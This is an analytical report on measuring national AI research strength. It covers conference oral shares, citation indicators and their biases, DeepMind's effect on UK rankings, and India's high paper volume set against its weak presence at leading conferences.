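Counting only the papers that a conference selects for talks reduces the effect of volume. ICLR (2026) lists 224 orals among 5,357 accepted papers in its fact sheet, or about 4%. American institutions overtake Chinese ones among the orals. SuanNi, in *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five*, gives the United States 222 oral papers (40.5%) and China 158 (28.8%).

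These figures must count affiliations rather than papers, because with 85 for Europe and 84 for the rest of the world they add up to 549, and there were only 224 orals. American institutions therefore had 40.5% of the affiliations on oral papers. *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*, by Data Party THU, gives the same figures, and both sources match the proportions that AI World published, so all three probably report one count. A fractional count of the 224 orals would show how much of the American lead depends on the counting method.

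Chinese institutions had about 40% of affiliations on all papers accepted at ICLR, but their share on the 224 orals was 11 points lower. If ICLR had picked the orals at random from the accepted papers, China's share would have been about 40%, give or take three or four points, so the gap is too large to be chance.

The meaning of the gap is less clear, because committees hardly agree on which papers deserve a talk. In the 2021 experiment, one NeurIPS committee chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Six papers were orals for one committee and would have been ordinary posters for the other. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the choice depends partly on how interesting a paper is to a broad audience.

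Purely random disagreement would bring each country's share of the orals closer to its share of all papers, so it cannot explain the American lead. The lead could exist because American papers were better or covered topics with wider appeal. Familiar names may also have helped. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that ICLR papers from the top ten institutions were more likely to be accepted than other papers with the same scores. But *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022), a study of 5,313 borderline ICLR papers, found only weak evidence that information about the authors affected decisions.

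Reviewers scored the 2026 orals higher than the posters, at 6.39 on average against 5.35, according to Paper Copilot. But the lowest-scoring oral averaged 4, below the typical poster. The orals are therefore reasonable evidence that the strongest American papers are ahead on average, but weak evidence about smaller groups of papers. For example, AITHYRA (2026), an Austrian institute, had three orals among its 20 accepted papers, when the average rate would have given it one. If the organisers had decided differently on two of those orals, it would have had the average number.

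### Travel, overload and AI-written papers

A conference's location affects who attends. When ICLR moved from Singapore in 2025 to Rio de Janeiro in 2026, in-person attendance fell from 10,435 to 7,054, although the number of accepted papers rose by 45%. The number of participants from Singapore fell from 947 (ICLR, 2025) to 200 or fewer. Attendance by country is therefore a poor measure of research. Travel can also affect the count of papers, since a researcher who expects to be refused a visa may submit to a journal or another conference instead, which acceptance and rejection figures would not show.

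Submissions have grown faster than the number of reviewers. ICLR had 68% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025 but only 18% more reviewers. For 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review. Submissions from China account for a large part of the growth at some conferences. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported particularly strong interest from China in its 2026 conference, which received nearly 29,000 papers. Universities that reward conference papers give their researchers another reason to submit.

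Overload also makes it easier to cheat. NeurIPS found evidence of collusion rings, groups of researchers who arrange to review each other's papers favourably. Its organisers responded by relying less on reviewers' requests for papers and more on automatic matching, which they think added a different kind of noise. At ICLR 2026, an attacker released the names of many authors and reviewers during the discussion period. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the organisers restored the earlier scores and appointed new area chairs to decide.

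ICLR has limited 2027 submissions to 20 papers per author, or one for new authors. The limit of 20 affects almost nobody, since only one author on Paper Copilot's 2026 list has more than 20 papers. The limit on new authors could matter more for national counts, because it may hold back countries with fast-growing AI research and many first-time authors. Submissions still more than doubled in 2027. Conferences have also begun testing AI to help reviewers, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML.

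AI tools let researchers write more papers, some of them carelessly. The organisers of ICLR 2026 used software to find references to publications that do not exist, a common mistake in AI-written text. The software also flagged some real references, for example when authors had translated a paper's title from another language. This error would have affected authors who cite work in other languages most, but at least three people checked each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it. By Paper Copilot's count, ICLR rejected 148 papers without review in 2025 and 903 in 2026, and the organisers attribute part of the rise to invented references. The organisers also flagged reviews that two detection programs had classified as entirely AI-written.

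These checks catch only careless use of AI. Largely AI-written papers with correct references still go to reviewers, and some mediocre ones will get in. If researchers in one country use AI to produce more papers than researchers elsewhere, that country's count of accepted papers will rise without a matching rise in its research capability. Nobody knows how large this effect is or which countries it favours. Arbuzov and colleagues could not tell whether AI had caused the jump in submissions for 2027.

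Preprint servers have the same problem without reviewers to limit it. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, describing the cap as a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and they rose again to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Co-authors can take turns submitting, because the cap applies to the person who submits a paper. It will probably restrict individuals who post many papers more than large teams, so national counts of preprints from before and after October 2026 are not strictly comparable.

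## What do citations add, and where do they mislead?

Reviewers judge a paper before anyone has used it. Citations reflect whether other researchers later build on it, so they can correct reviewers' mistakes. But citations also have biases, some of which favour particular countries.

### Four indicators

A country's total citations are all the citations its papers have received, usually given as a share of the world's total. The total can be high because the papers are influential, because the country publishes many of them, or because its researchers work in fields where papers have long reference lists.

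Field-normalised citations remove the effects of size and field. The analyst divides each paper's citations, *c*, by the average for papers of the same field and year, *e*, and takes the mean over the country's *N* papers:

field-normalised citations = (1/*N*) × Σ(*c*/*e*)

Suppose AI papers from 2022 have 20 citations on average and those from 2024 have five. A 2022 paper with 60 citations and a 2024 paper with 15 both score 3, because each has three times the average for its year. A country whose papers match the world average scores 1. Elsevier's version of this score also accounts for document type, so it compares review articles only with other review articles, according to the UK government's *International comparison of the UK research base, 2025* (2025).

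Normalising citations by field can change a country's standing considerably. Across all fields, China published 25.4% of the world's papers in 2022 and received 35.7% of the citations, so its average paper had about 1.4 times as many citations as the world average. But its field-normalised score, which compares papers with similar ones, was below 1.13, probably because Chinese researchers concentrate on heavily cited fields. The UK had almost the same raw ratio (8.8% of citations from 6.0% of papers) but a normalised score of 1.54.

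Top-decile share is the percentage of a country's papers that are among the 10% most cited in their field and year. For the world as a whole, it is 10% by definition. Another common, similar-sounding figure is the country's share of all the world's highly cited papers. For example, the UK government puts China's share of the top 1% at 46.4% for 2022, which means that Chinese institutions appear on 46.4% of those papers, not that 46.4% of Chinese papers are in the top 1%.

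The fourth indicator, a country's share of the 100 most cited papers of a year, is an extreme case of this second kind.

### Totals and rates

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Papers in the top decile | 1,000 | 250 |
| Top-decile share | 10% | 25% |

Country A has 1,000 highly cited papers, four times as many as country B, but 25% of B's papers are highly cited, 2.5 times A's rate. The count measures how much influential research a country produces, and the rate measures how likely one of its papers is to be influential.

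The total number of influential papers matters more than the rate for a country's research capability, because 1,000 influential papers contain more useful results than 250. The rate also depends on how much routine work a country publishes. If A's researchers stopped writing 5,000 papers that nobody cites, its rate would double to about 20%, although it would have no more good research than before. But the total alone doesn't show how much effort it took to produce. If B is a tenth of A's size, B's researchers are doing better work on average.

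### Who has the most citations in AI?

China had the largest share of AI citations in 2024, at 20.6%, followed by Europe with 19.5% and the United States with 12.6%, according to Stanford HAI. But the average American or European paper had about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one, based on dividing each share of citations by the matching share of publications (1.16 for China, 1.73 for the United States and 1.76 for Europe). This is a rough estimate because it does not adjust for subfield.

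Digital Science gives China about twice as large a share of citations, at more than 40% of "global citation attention". The figure comes from a July 2025 report on AI research from 2000 to 2024 by the company's chief executive, Daniel Hook. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) is the company's summary. According to the report, China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, the UK and the European Union combined.

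Part of the difference comes from papers whose country is unknown. If their share of citations matched their share of publications, excluding them would raise China's citation share in Stanford HAI's data to roughly 34%.

Much of the rest probably comes from differing definitions of AI. Hook counted about 60,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024, less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's 258,000. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) describes a white paper that attributes 273,900 AI publications to China, 29% of the total, which implies about 940,000 worldwide. A definition that yields about fifteen times as many papers as Hook's includes a lot of work that only applies AI. The 40% and the 20.6% are therefore shares of different sets of papers, but China is well ahead of the United States in both.

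### The 100 most cited papers

American institutions still lead at the very top, by a shrinking margin. Stanford HAI counts the countries on the 100 most cited AI papers of each year:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

In 2024 Hong Kong had 15 papers, Australia 14, the UK nine, Germany eight, Switzerland seven, Singapore six, Canada five and India four. None of these eight had more than ten in any of the three earlier years. Some of their rise comes from whole counting and a growing number of joint papers. The ten places in the chart had a total of 119 credits in 2023 and 155 in 2024, although the number of papers was the same in both years.

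A list of 100 papers can show only large differences. The list is not a random sample, but luck helps decide which papers reach it, so we can estimate the effect of chance by treating each place as an independent draw. A country that expects 46 places would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.46 × 0.54), or about five. The American fall of 18 places is about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the change between two such lists, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Part of the fall may come from companies, whose papers on the list fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. China's rise of eight places is only 1.2 times the standard deviation and could be luck, as could the American lead of five places in 2024.

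Counts for smaller countries are even weaker evidence of research strength. India's four papers could easily have been two or six by chance. Australia had six papers in 2021, two in 2023 and 14 in 2024. That last jump is too large to be this kind of chance variation, but no country's research improves sevenfold in a year, so a few widely shared papers are a more likely cause.

The way the list is made adds more uncertainty. Stanford HAI takes the 150 most cited papers of each year from OpenAlex and cuts them to 100 by "careful review", without giving the criteria. It dates a paper by its latest version, so a 2022 preprint that a journal published in 2024 counts as a 2024 paper, with two extra years of citations. The most cited 10% of a year's AI papers would be a more reliable measure, since that group contains about 26,000 papers and chance would matter only for very small countries.

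### The UK's high rate

The UK resembles country B. Elsevier analysed AI papers published between 2015 and 2024 and found that 26.7% of the UK's were among the world's 10% most cited, compared with 18.2% of AI papers globally (Times Higher Education, *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged*, 2026).

If AI papers were compared only with each other, the global share in the most-cited tenth would be 10%. It is 18.2%, so the comparison group must be wider. The article does not name the group, but it is most likely papers in all fields. AI papers attract more citations than most, so more than a tenth of them would reach the top tenth of that group. The UK's 26.7% therefore combines an advantage from working on AI with one from working in the UK.

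About 26.7% of British AI papers were highly cited, compared with 18.2% of AI papers in general, so British papers were about 1.5 times as likely to be highly cited. If that ratio also held for a top tenth drawn from AI alone, about 15% of the UK's papers would be in it, which is good but much less striking than 26.7%. Similarly, Elsevier placed 41.3% of the UK's AI papers and 28.7% of all AI papers in the top 10% of journals, a ratio of 1.4.

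Sarah Main, a vice-president at Elsevier, told the magazine that the UK represented "over a quarter of the world's most highly cited" AI research. This confuses the share of UK papers that are highly cited with the UK's share of the world's highly cited papers. The UK published 5.9% of the world's AI papers in 2015 and 4.6% in 2024. If its papers were highly cited at 1.5 times the global rate, it would have about 7% of the world's highly cited AI papers in 2024.

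Some of the UK's citation advantage comes from international collaboration. The UK government reports that 60.4% of UK papers in all fields had a foreign co-author in 2022, the highest share among the twelve countries it compared and more than twice China's. Between 2018 and 2022, international papers had a normalised citation score of 1.88 for the UK and 1.81 for China, while papers by several institutions in one country scored 1.35 and 1.03 respectively. The UK still leads China on domestic papers, but the gap in their overall averages is partly due to the UK's larger share of international papers. Google DeepMind, whose London papers count as British, may also raise the UK's citation rate in AI.

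Elsevier also looked at influence outside research. Policy documents cite 5.5% of UK AI papers, compared with 2.1% globally, and patents cite 9%, compared with 7.5% globally. The UK's lead is smaller in patent citations, the measure closest to industrial use.

### Recent papers and different subfields

The UK government estimates that a paper's citation count takes about three years to approach its final level, so it ended its 2025 comparison at 2022. Stanford HAI published its 2024 figures long before three years had passed, and warns that its list of 100 can change as citations accumulate. Raw totals also understate countries whose research output is growing fast, because a larger share of their work is too new to have many citations. Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its year corrects for this, but the averages for recent years are small, so a few early citations can change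 a paper's score a lot.

The wait for citations may be getting shorter in AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It found that knowledge now spreads faster in all five subfields it compared, and that computer vision had the strongest academic influence. Normalising citations by the average for all of AI is therefore too coarse. If the average AI paper has 20 citations and the average vision paper has 30, a country that publishes only average vision papers will score 1.5. Dividing by the vision average instead would give it a score of 1.

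Citation counts also depend on the database. Elsevier's figures come from Scopus, which concentrates on peer-reviewed work. CSET included arXiv preprints in an older comparison of influential papers because company laboratories often publish their latest results only there. A count without preprints will miss some of the most influential work by companies, and most of the important companies are American.

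### Citing one's own country

Researchers cite colleagues in their own country more than one would expect from the country's size, a tendency called home bias. Some of these are self-citations, in which authors cite their own earlier papers.

*Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) examines 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals, covering 20 broad fields of science. It uses a form of fractional counting to measure 202 million citations to those articles from anywhere in the Web of Science database.

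A large country will cite itself often even if its researchers pay no attention to nationality. If a country writes 20% of the world's papers, about 20% of the citations to any paper should come from there, including citations to its own papers. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract that expected share:

home bias = (citations from home ÷ all citations received) − (country's papers ÷ world's papers)

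| | Citations from home | Expected from size | Home bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 |

China's home bias in citations was the largest of any major country, and the largest in 18 of the 20 fields. It was already 28.5 points in 2000 and has grown steadily since. After Qiu and colleagues controlled for distance, language and trends in each field, China's bias was still about 29 points above the average country's. To test whether China is inward-looking in general, they also looked at trade in goods and services, and found that its home bias in exports was among the lowest.

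On raw totals, the United States came first with more than 81 million citations and China second with 16.9 million, ahead of the UK (13.8 million) and Germany (12.2 million). Scaling each country's home citations (those from papers in the same country) down to the expected level removes about 42% of China's total. That leaves China with about 9.8 million citations, in fourth place. Its rank in citations per paper falls from 14th to 20th.

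Whether the correction is fair depends on why Chinese researchers cite each other. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some do it to please senior colleagues who control grants and promotions. As evidence, they show that in countries with strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic as the paper they cite, but they did not test the causes directly. Researchers in one country may also specialise in the same narrow problems, read each other's work earlier and meet more often, and citations that come about this way are genuine.

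Citation counts also have a bias against China, which the correction doesn't address. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022), by the same three economists, found that in chemistry, American researchers cite Chinese articles half as often as articles from other countries. After careful controls for quality, the gap was still 28%. If every foreign country undercited Chinese research by that much in every field, correcting for it would raise China's corrected total from 9.8 to about 12.6 million, more than Germany's total before any correction. That is a strong assumption, but the estimate shows that fourth place is probably too low, just as second place was probably too high.

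The figures do not apply directly to AI. The study covers journals, so it leaves out the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. China's share of AI papers is also much larger than its 14.9% of all science, so Chinese AI papers should receive more of their citations from home even without any bias. It is reasonable to discount China's AI citation totals somewhat, but nobody has worked out by how much.

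### Surveys, datasets and software

Some papers collect citations for reasons that have little to do with new ideas. Authors can cite a survey, which summarises the work on a topic, instead of listing dozens of papers in their introductions. Convention requires researchers who use a dataset or piece of software to cite the paper that introduced it, even if the dataset or software played only a minor part in their work. The UK government says a paper can also collect citations because few alternatives exist, or because others cite it as an example of a mistake.

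Surveys and papers that introduce datasets or software are often valuable, and building a dataset that a whole field adopts takes skill. But a survey can top the citation lists without containing new results, and its citations count toward national totals just as those of original research do. Elsevier compares papers with others of the same document type, which helps with review articles in journals but not with datasets and software, because its database classifies the papers that introduce them as ordinary conference papers.

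A single highly cited paper can greatly raise a small country's citation figures. Suppose a country has 1,000 papers with ten citations each, exactly the world average, and then publishes a popular dataset that receives 5,000 citations. Its total rises from 10,000 to 15,000, and its field-normalised score rises from 1 to about 1.5. Its top-decile share rises by only 0.1 percentage points, because the dataset counts as one highly cited paper, however many citations it has. For a small country, the top-decile share is therefore the most reliable of the four indicators. The number of papers among the 100 most cited is the least reliable, because a single survey paper with authors in five countries adds one to each country's count.

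## How much of a country's standing rests on one or two laboratories?

A single laboratory can raise a country's citation figures if it regularly publishes some of the world's most cited papers. The best-documented example is DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded in London in 2010 and Google bought in 2014.

### The UK with and without DeepMind

In March 2023, Paul Nightingale of the University of Sussex and James Phillips, a former government science adviser, published a study of the 100 most cited AI papers of each year from 2020 to 2022. The technology news site Verdict reports that the UK received 7.84% of the citations to these papers. Without DeepMind, its share was 1.86%, about three quarters lower.

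The United States had 71% and China 11%, according to Times Higher Education's *UK science 'smashed' by US and China in priority areas* (2023). Without DeepMind, the UK was well behind France (4.9%) and Germany (4.2%), and close to Australia (2.1%) and Switzerland (1.7%).

Claims about the strength of British science often cite the UK's 13% share of the world's most cited 1% of papers. Nightingale and Phillips objected that this measure covers about 18,000 papers a year, when in some subjects only a dozen or so change the field. They therefore chose a short list.

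The UK's 1.86% share is equivalent to five or six average papers out of 300, so one more or one fewer could have changed its position relative to Australia or Switzerland. Its gap with France is equivalent to about nine papers, which is harder to explain by chance.

The study had not been peer reviewed. Times Higher Education describes its percentages as shares of authors, while Verdict describes them as shares of citations. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, gives the starting figure as 7.2% instead of 7.84%. All three put the UK's share without DeepMind at about 1.9%.

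The data probably came from Zeta Alpha, a company that makes a search tool for research papers, because Phillips worked with it on a ranking of AI institutions. In *Must read*, Zavrel (2023) explains how the company compiled its own lists for the same three years. Staff dated each paper by its first appearance, usually as a preprint, and ranked the papers by Google Scholar citations. They used the language model GPT-3 to extract authors' affiliations and countries, then checked the results by hand.

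By Zeta Alpha's count, 16 of the 100 most cited papers of 2022 had a British affiliation, compared with 68 for the United States and 27 for China. DeepMind contributed to 11 of the 16, or 69%, up from 60% in the two earlier years. These counts also depend on the list used, since Stanford HAI's list for the same year has ten fewer American papers and at most ten British ones.

### Is there a newer figure?

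Nobody appears to have repeated the calculation with papers from after 2022. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* (2025) says that without DeepMind the UK would be level with Hong Kong, but it uses the 2023 figures. An earlier report with the same main title, by Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), uses them too. Both reports rely on the same calculation, so they do not confirm it independently.

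The closest thing to an update is Zeta Alpha's list for 2023, published in *Analyzing the homerun year for LLMs* (Parisot and Zavrel, 2024). The UK fell out of the top three and had its lowest count in four years. Parisot and Zavrel attribute this mainly to Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its American research group, in April 2023. They note that the researchers had not necessarily moved.

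The merger may not explain the whole fall. Google had 22 papers among the 100 most cited of 2022 but only 10 among those of 2023, even after absorbing DeepMind. Parisot and Zavrel say that Google and OpenAI had become more secretive and were publishing less. If so, some of the UK's decline came from a company's decision to publish fewer papers, and that part doesn't show that its London researchers had become less capable.

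Parisot and Zavrel also give DeepMind six papers in the 2022 list, not 11, without explaining the difference. With six, DeepMind would account for 38% of the UK's papers that year instead of 69%. The UK still depends heavily on DeepMind at the lower figure, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

### The Science|Business count

A broader count of European research also puts DeepMind far ahead of other institutions. Science|Business' *Google's DeepMind leads European scoreboard in AI citations* (2024) counts citations to AI papers from 2020 to 2024 in Web of Science and credits each paper to its first author's institution. DeepMind's papers had 15,213 citations, more than the next seven European institutions combined. Germany's Max Planck Society and King's College London came next, with just over 3,000 each.

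Most of DeepMind's citations came from one 2021 paper on AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold is a major AI result, and biologists cite the paper when they use AlphaFold's predictions, much as researchers cite a popular dataset. The Max Planck Society's most cited paper describes ColabFold, a tool built on AlphaFold, so the runner-up's total also depended partly on DeepMind's work.

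The Science|Business count uses a looser definition of AI than Zeta Alpha's. Its most cited paper from King's College London is about the effects of long COVID. Counting only first authors also means that a British university gets no credit for work that DeepMind led.

### Removing the top laboratory everywhere

Nightingale and Phillips excluded DeepMind's papers because they were studying how far scientific advances depend on a few unusual organisations. A reader who commented on the Times Higher Education article objected that there was no apparent reason for the exclusion. The comparison with France and Germany was still unfair, because it left out the UK's strongest institution and kept theirs.

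A fair test removes the largest institution from every country's total. If a country has *C* papers or citations and *L* of them come from its largest institution, it loses a fraction *L*/*C*. No one seems to have run this test across many countries, but published totals allow rough estimates for a few.

| Measure | Country | Total | Largest institution | Fall without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most cited papers of 2022 (Zeta Alpha) | UK | 16 | DeepMind, 11 | 69% |
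| | United States | 68 | Google, at most 22 | at most 32% |
| Citations to AI papers, 2020–24 (Science\|Business) | UK | 29,000 | DeepMind, 15,213 | 52% |
| | Germany | 13,000 | Max Planck Society, over 3,000 | 23% or more |
| Author entries at NeurIPS 2025 (Paper Copilot) | China | 12,046 | Tsinghua, 859 | 7% |
| | United States | 9,058 | at most 607 | at most 7% |

The American figure for 2022 is an upper limit, because some of Google's 22 papers may have come from outside the United States or had co-authors at other American institutions. The limit for NeurIPS comes from Paper Copilot's list of affiliations. Tsinghua and Peking University rank first and second on that list, so no American institution can have more entries than Peking University's 607. A company could have more in total if its researchers list it under several names.

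The UK depends on its top laboratory much more than Germany does, but without each country's top laboratory, the UK still leads Germany in the Science|Business count, with about 13,800 citations to fewer than 10,000. In the 2023 study, Germany's share would have to fall by 56%, and France's by 62%, to match the UK's 1.86%. The Max Planck Society seems to account for much less of Germany's share than that, so the UK would probably still trail Germany on that shorter list.

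The two results differ partly because DeepMind publishes few papers relative to its influence. Zavrel found that it was not among the 20 organisations that publish the most AI papers. Removing it therefore greatly changes a list of 100 papers but would hardly affect a measure based on thousands of papers, such as Elsevier's finding that 26.7% of British AI papers are highly cited.

The test has weaknesses. The Max Planck Society is a network of dozens of institutes and DeepMind is a single laboratory, so the German figure would be lower if it were based on one institute. Small countries have fewer institutions and usually lose a larger share, so Germany and France are better comparisons for the UK than the United States or China.

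Joint papers also make it hard to separate one laboratory's contribution from the rest of the country's. One of the most cited papers of 2020 came from DeepMind and Imperial College London. Excluding it removes Imperial's credit too, while removing only DeepMind's credit leaves the UK's paper count unchanged. Nightingale and Phillips excluded whole papers, according to Times Higher Education, so their 1.86% probably understates British universities' contribution.

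### Other countries

Canada's strongest institution, Mila in Montreal, is publicly funded. It had over 80 papers at NeurIPS 2025, the most of any Canadian institution. Macon-Cooney and colleagues report that it ranked 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers on a fairly small budget, and treat this as evidence that public laboratories can compete with companies. Canada's university research is also spread more widely than Britain's. Nightingale and Phillips found four Canadian universities but only one British university among the 100 institutions with the most top papers.

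France was ahead of Germany on the 2023 study's shorter list, but Science|Business's longer list puts Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland ahead of France. Company laboratories might explain part of the difference, because Meta and Google have researchers in Paris and publish much of their work as preprints and conference papers, which Web of Science covers less fully than journals. Nobody seems to have published a count that separates company laboratories from the rest in France, Switzerland or Israel, so this is a guess.

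Tecnalia, a research centre in San Sebastián, Spain, wrote an overview of explainable AI that had almost 2,900 citations. Spain's total must be below Germany's 13,000, so this one paper supplied more than a fifth of Spain's citations.

In some smaller countries, universities are the dominant institutions. AI World lists the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates, which opened only in 2019, among the institutions that stood out at NeurIPS 2025. It also names KAIST in South Korea and two universities in Singapore.

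### Location and ownership

A paper that DeepMind's researchers write in London counts for the UK in any ranking by affiliation, even though an American company receives the laboratory's profits and decides what it works on and publishes. The computers it uses may be in a third country. A ranking by ownership would count the same paper for the United States.

Most paper counts go by where the authors are located, but a lab's ownership can also affect the result. When a paper did not clearly show an author's country, Zeta Alpha's 2023 method used the country of the organisation's headquarters. A paper labelled only "DeepMind" would therefore count as British and one labelled "Google" as American, even if the same people wrote both. This may be how the 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain lowered the UK's count.

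Some statistics on business research assign all of a company's research to its owner's country. The Soft Machines blog post *The world of business R&D (and the UK's place in that world)* gives the example of Jaguar Land Rover, whose large British research programme counts as Indian because its parent company is Tata Motors. Overseas-owned companies do roughly half of the UK's business research, a very high proportion for a country of its size, so DeepMind's foreign ownership is not unusual in Britain.

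### Does a foreign-owned laboratory add to national capability?

People who count DeepMind as part of Britain's AI capability point to its staff. Hassabis said that Britain's universities and pool of talent had put the country at the cutting edge of AI (Reuters, *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says*, 2025). He runs the laboratory and has an interest in saying so, but critics of its ownership agree about the talent. Macon-Cooney and colleagues write that DeepMind's headquarters has drawn exceptional people to London.

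Some of those people go on to start companies. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* cites Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021. But Isomorphic, like DeepMind, belongs to Google's parent company, so it brings the UK more research jobs without any more control. Some people also leave the UK. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, now runs AI at Microsoft, and the Tony Blair Institute says many leading researchers and teams have moved from the UK to the United States.

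Others argue that a country cannot rely on research it does not control. Macon-Cooney and colleagues call the UK "overly dependent on a single US-owned and funded entity". In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked DeepMind's sale to Google, and whether it could still buy DeepMind back. Soft Machines adds that foreign-owned research may be easier to move abroad.

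Buying DeepMind back would have been expensive. Macon-Cooney and colleagues put its budget before the merger at about £1 billion a year, ten times the £100 million the government set aside for its whole AI taskforce in 2023. DeepMind gave access to computing power as a reason for selling, according to the AI Now Institute, which puts the UK's share of the world's computing capacity at 1.4%. An independent DeepMind might therefore have produced less, leaving the UK with full control of the laboratory but a smaller share of the top papers.

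Counting laboratories by location is still the better way to measure a country's research capability, because that is where the researchers work. But capability that depends on a foreign owner is less secure. If Google closed its London laboratory, some of the researchers would join British universities and startups, others would leave the country, and all would lose access to Google's computers. The UK's figures would then end up between those with and without DeepMind, and how far they fell would depend largely on whether the researchers found jobs and computing power in Britain.

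## Does a large university output mean strong research?

India is DeepMind's opposite, a country that publishes a great many AI papers and has few at the leading conferences.

### India's two rankings

Chahal, Abdulla and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping India's AI Potential*, found 84,384 AI papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author in India. They merged records from five sources, including Web of Science, arXiv and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, and counted papers in many languages. The study ranks India fourth in the world, just behind the UK. Many people quote the ranking as third, which comes from a press summary on CSET's website. China had 471,726 papers and the United States 310,562.

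More recent counts depend heavily on the definition of AI. In Stanford HAI's data, India produced 7.6% of the world's AI publications in 2024, or about 19,600 papers. The Centre for Society and Policy at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) searched Web of Science for AI keywords and found 13,526 that year, up from 869 in 2015. *Trends and Trajectories in India's STEM Research for the period 2014-2023*, by another IISc group (Kumar, Chandan and Koley, 2026), used the same database but covered mainly journal papers. It counted about 2,400 AI papers in 2022, compared with 10,861 in the keyword search. India's output is large and growing fast on the broad definitions, but no single figure for it means much.

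India's conference record is much weaker. Change Engine, an Indian company that supports AI startups, studied ten top conferences in AI, machine learning and data engineering. India had 1.4% of the papers from 2018 to 2023 and ranked 14th, according to The Wire, while the United States had 30.4% and China 22.8%. Neither The Wire nor Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research* explains how the company divided joint papers between countries. A different counting rule might move India a few places, but it could not raise India's share from 1.4% to 7.6%.

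The two rankings count few of the same papers. If India still had 1.4% of the papers at NeurIPS and ICML, that would be about 165 a year, less than 1% of its AI output. India's rank by volume would not change if it doubled its number of leading conference papers or lost them all.

Figures for 2025 suggest little has improved. India is not among the eight countries with the most author entries in Paper Copilot's list for NeurIPS 2025, so its share was under 1.8%. Praas and colleagues single out no Indian universities at that conference. The Carnegie Endowment study also shows India declining, although it found Asia outside China rising.

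Change Engine estimated that India would need to increase its conference papers by at least 40% a year to reach a 5% share within five years. At 40%, India's output would grow 5.4-fold in that time, but its share would rise from 1.4% to 5% only if the conferences themselves grew by less than 9% a year. If they grew by 45% a year, ICLR's growth rate in 2026, India's share would fall despite the 40% growth.

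### Who writes the papers, and where they appear

Private universities produce much of India's AI research output. *Mapping India's AI ecosystem* (Cavaglioni, 2026) names SRM, Saveetha, Chitkara, Vellore Institute of Technology (VIT) and Koneru Lakshmaiah as key research organisations. All five are private and teach mostly undergraduates. The list omits IISc and the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the state-funded institutes that select students by highly competitive exams. Chennai led Indian cities in 2025 with 579 papers, ahead of Delhi with 517. Bengaluru, the home of IISc, had 318.

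The Centre for Society and Policy found the same pattern for 2015 to 2024. The ten most productive private institutions published 10,727 AI papers in that period, and the ten most productive public ones published 8,717. Some papers count more than once because Saveetha and VIT each appear under two names, so the twenty institutions account for at most 34% of India's 56,641 papers. Most of the country's AI papers therefore come from colleges on neither list.

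Kumar and colleagues classify Indian science and engineering papers by their journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its recent papers receive. They found that 32% of Indian papers were in the top quartile of journals, compared with 44% worldwide, and 15% were in the bottom quartile, compared with 11% worldwide. About half of the papers from the IITs, IISc and similar institutes were in the top quartile, compared with 29% of those from private universities. The data exclude conference papers and cover far more than AI, so they describe publishing at Indian universities in general.

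Indian researchers also present a lot of work at conferences in India. *Assessing Research Impact in Indian Conference Proceedings* (2025) studied conferences held there from 2019 to 2023 and found that 64.5% of the papers had no citations and another 17.5% had exactly one. Authors based only in India wrote 85% of the papers.

Few Indian AI papers have a foreign co-author. Chahal and colleagues put the share at 16% for 2010 to 2019, the lowest of the ten countries with the most AI papers. Kumar and colleagues give 20% for 2014 to 2023. In the Chahal study, India ranked fourth by papers but 15th by citations, and the low rate of collaboration probably contributed to the lower citation rank. At the conferences held in India, papers by Indian and foreign authors together averaged 1.44 citations, compared with 0.97 for papers by Indian authors alone. Some of that difference would exist even if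 collaboration had no effect on citations, because foreign researchers tend to choose good collaborators.

### What promotion rules and rankings reward

India's University Grants Commission (UGC) sets the rules for appointing and promoting teachers at most universities. Its 2018 regulations gave an engineer at least eight points for a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, with more if the journal had a high impact factor, and seven for a paper presented at an international conference abroad. A NeurIPS paper therefore earned a lecturer less credit than a paper in a minor journal. Until 2022, the UGC also required doctoral students to publish a journal paper before submitting a thesis. The IITs and IISc set their own rules.

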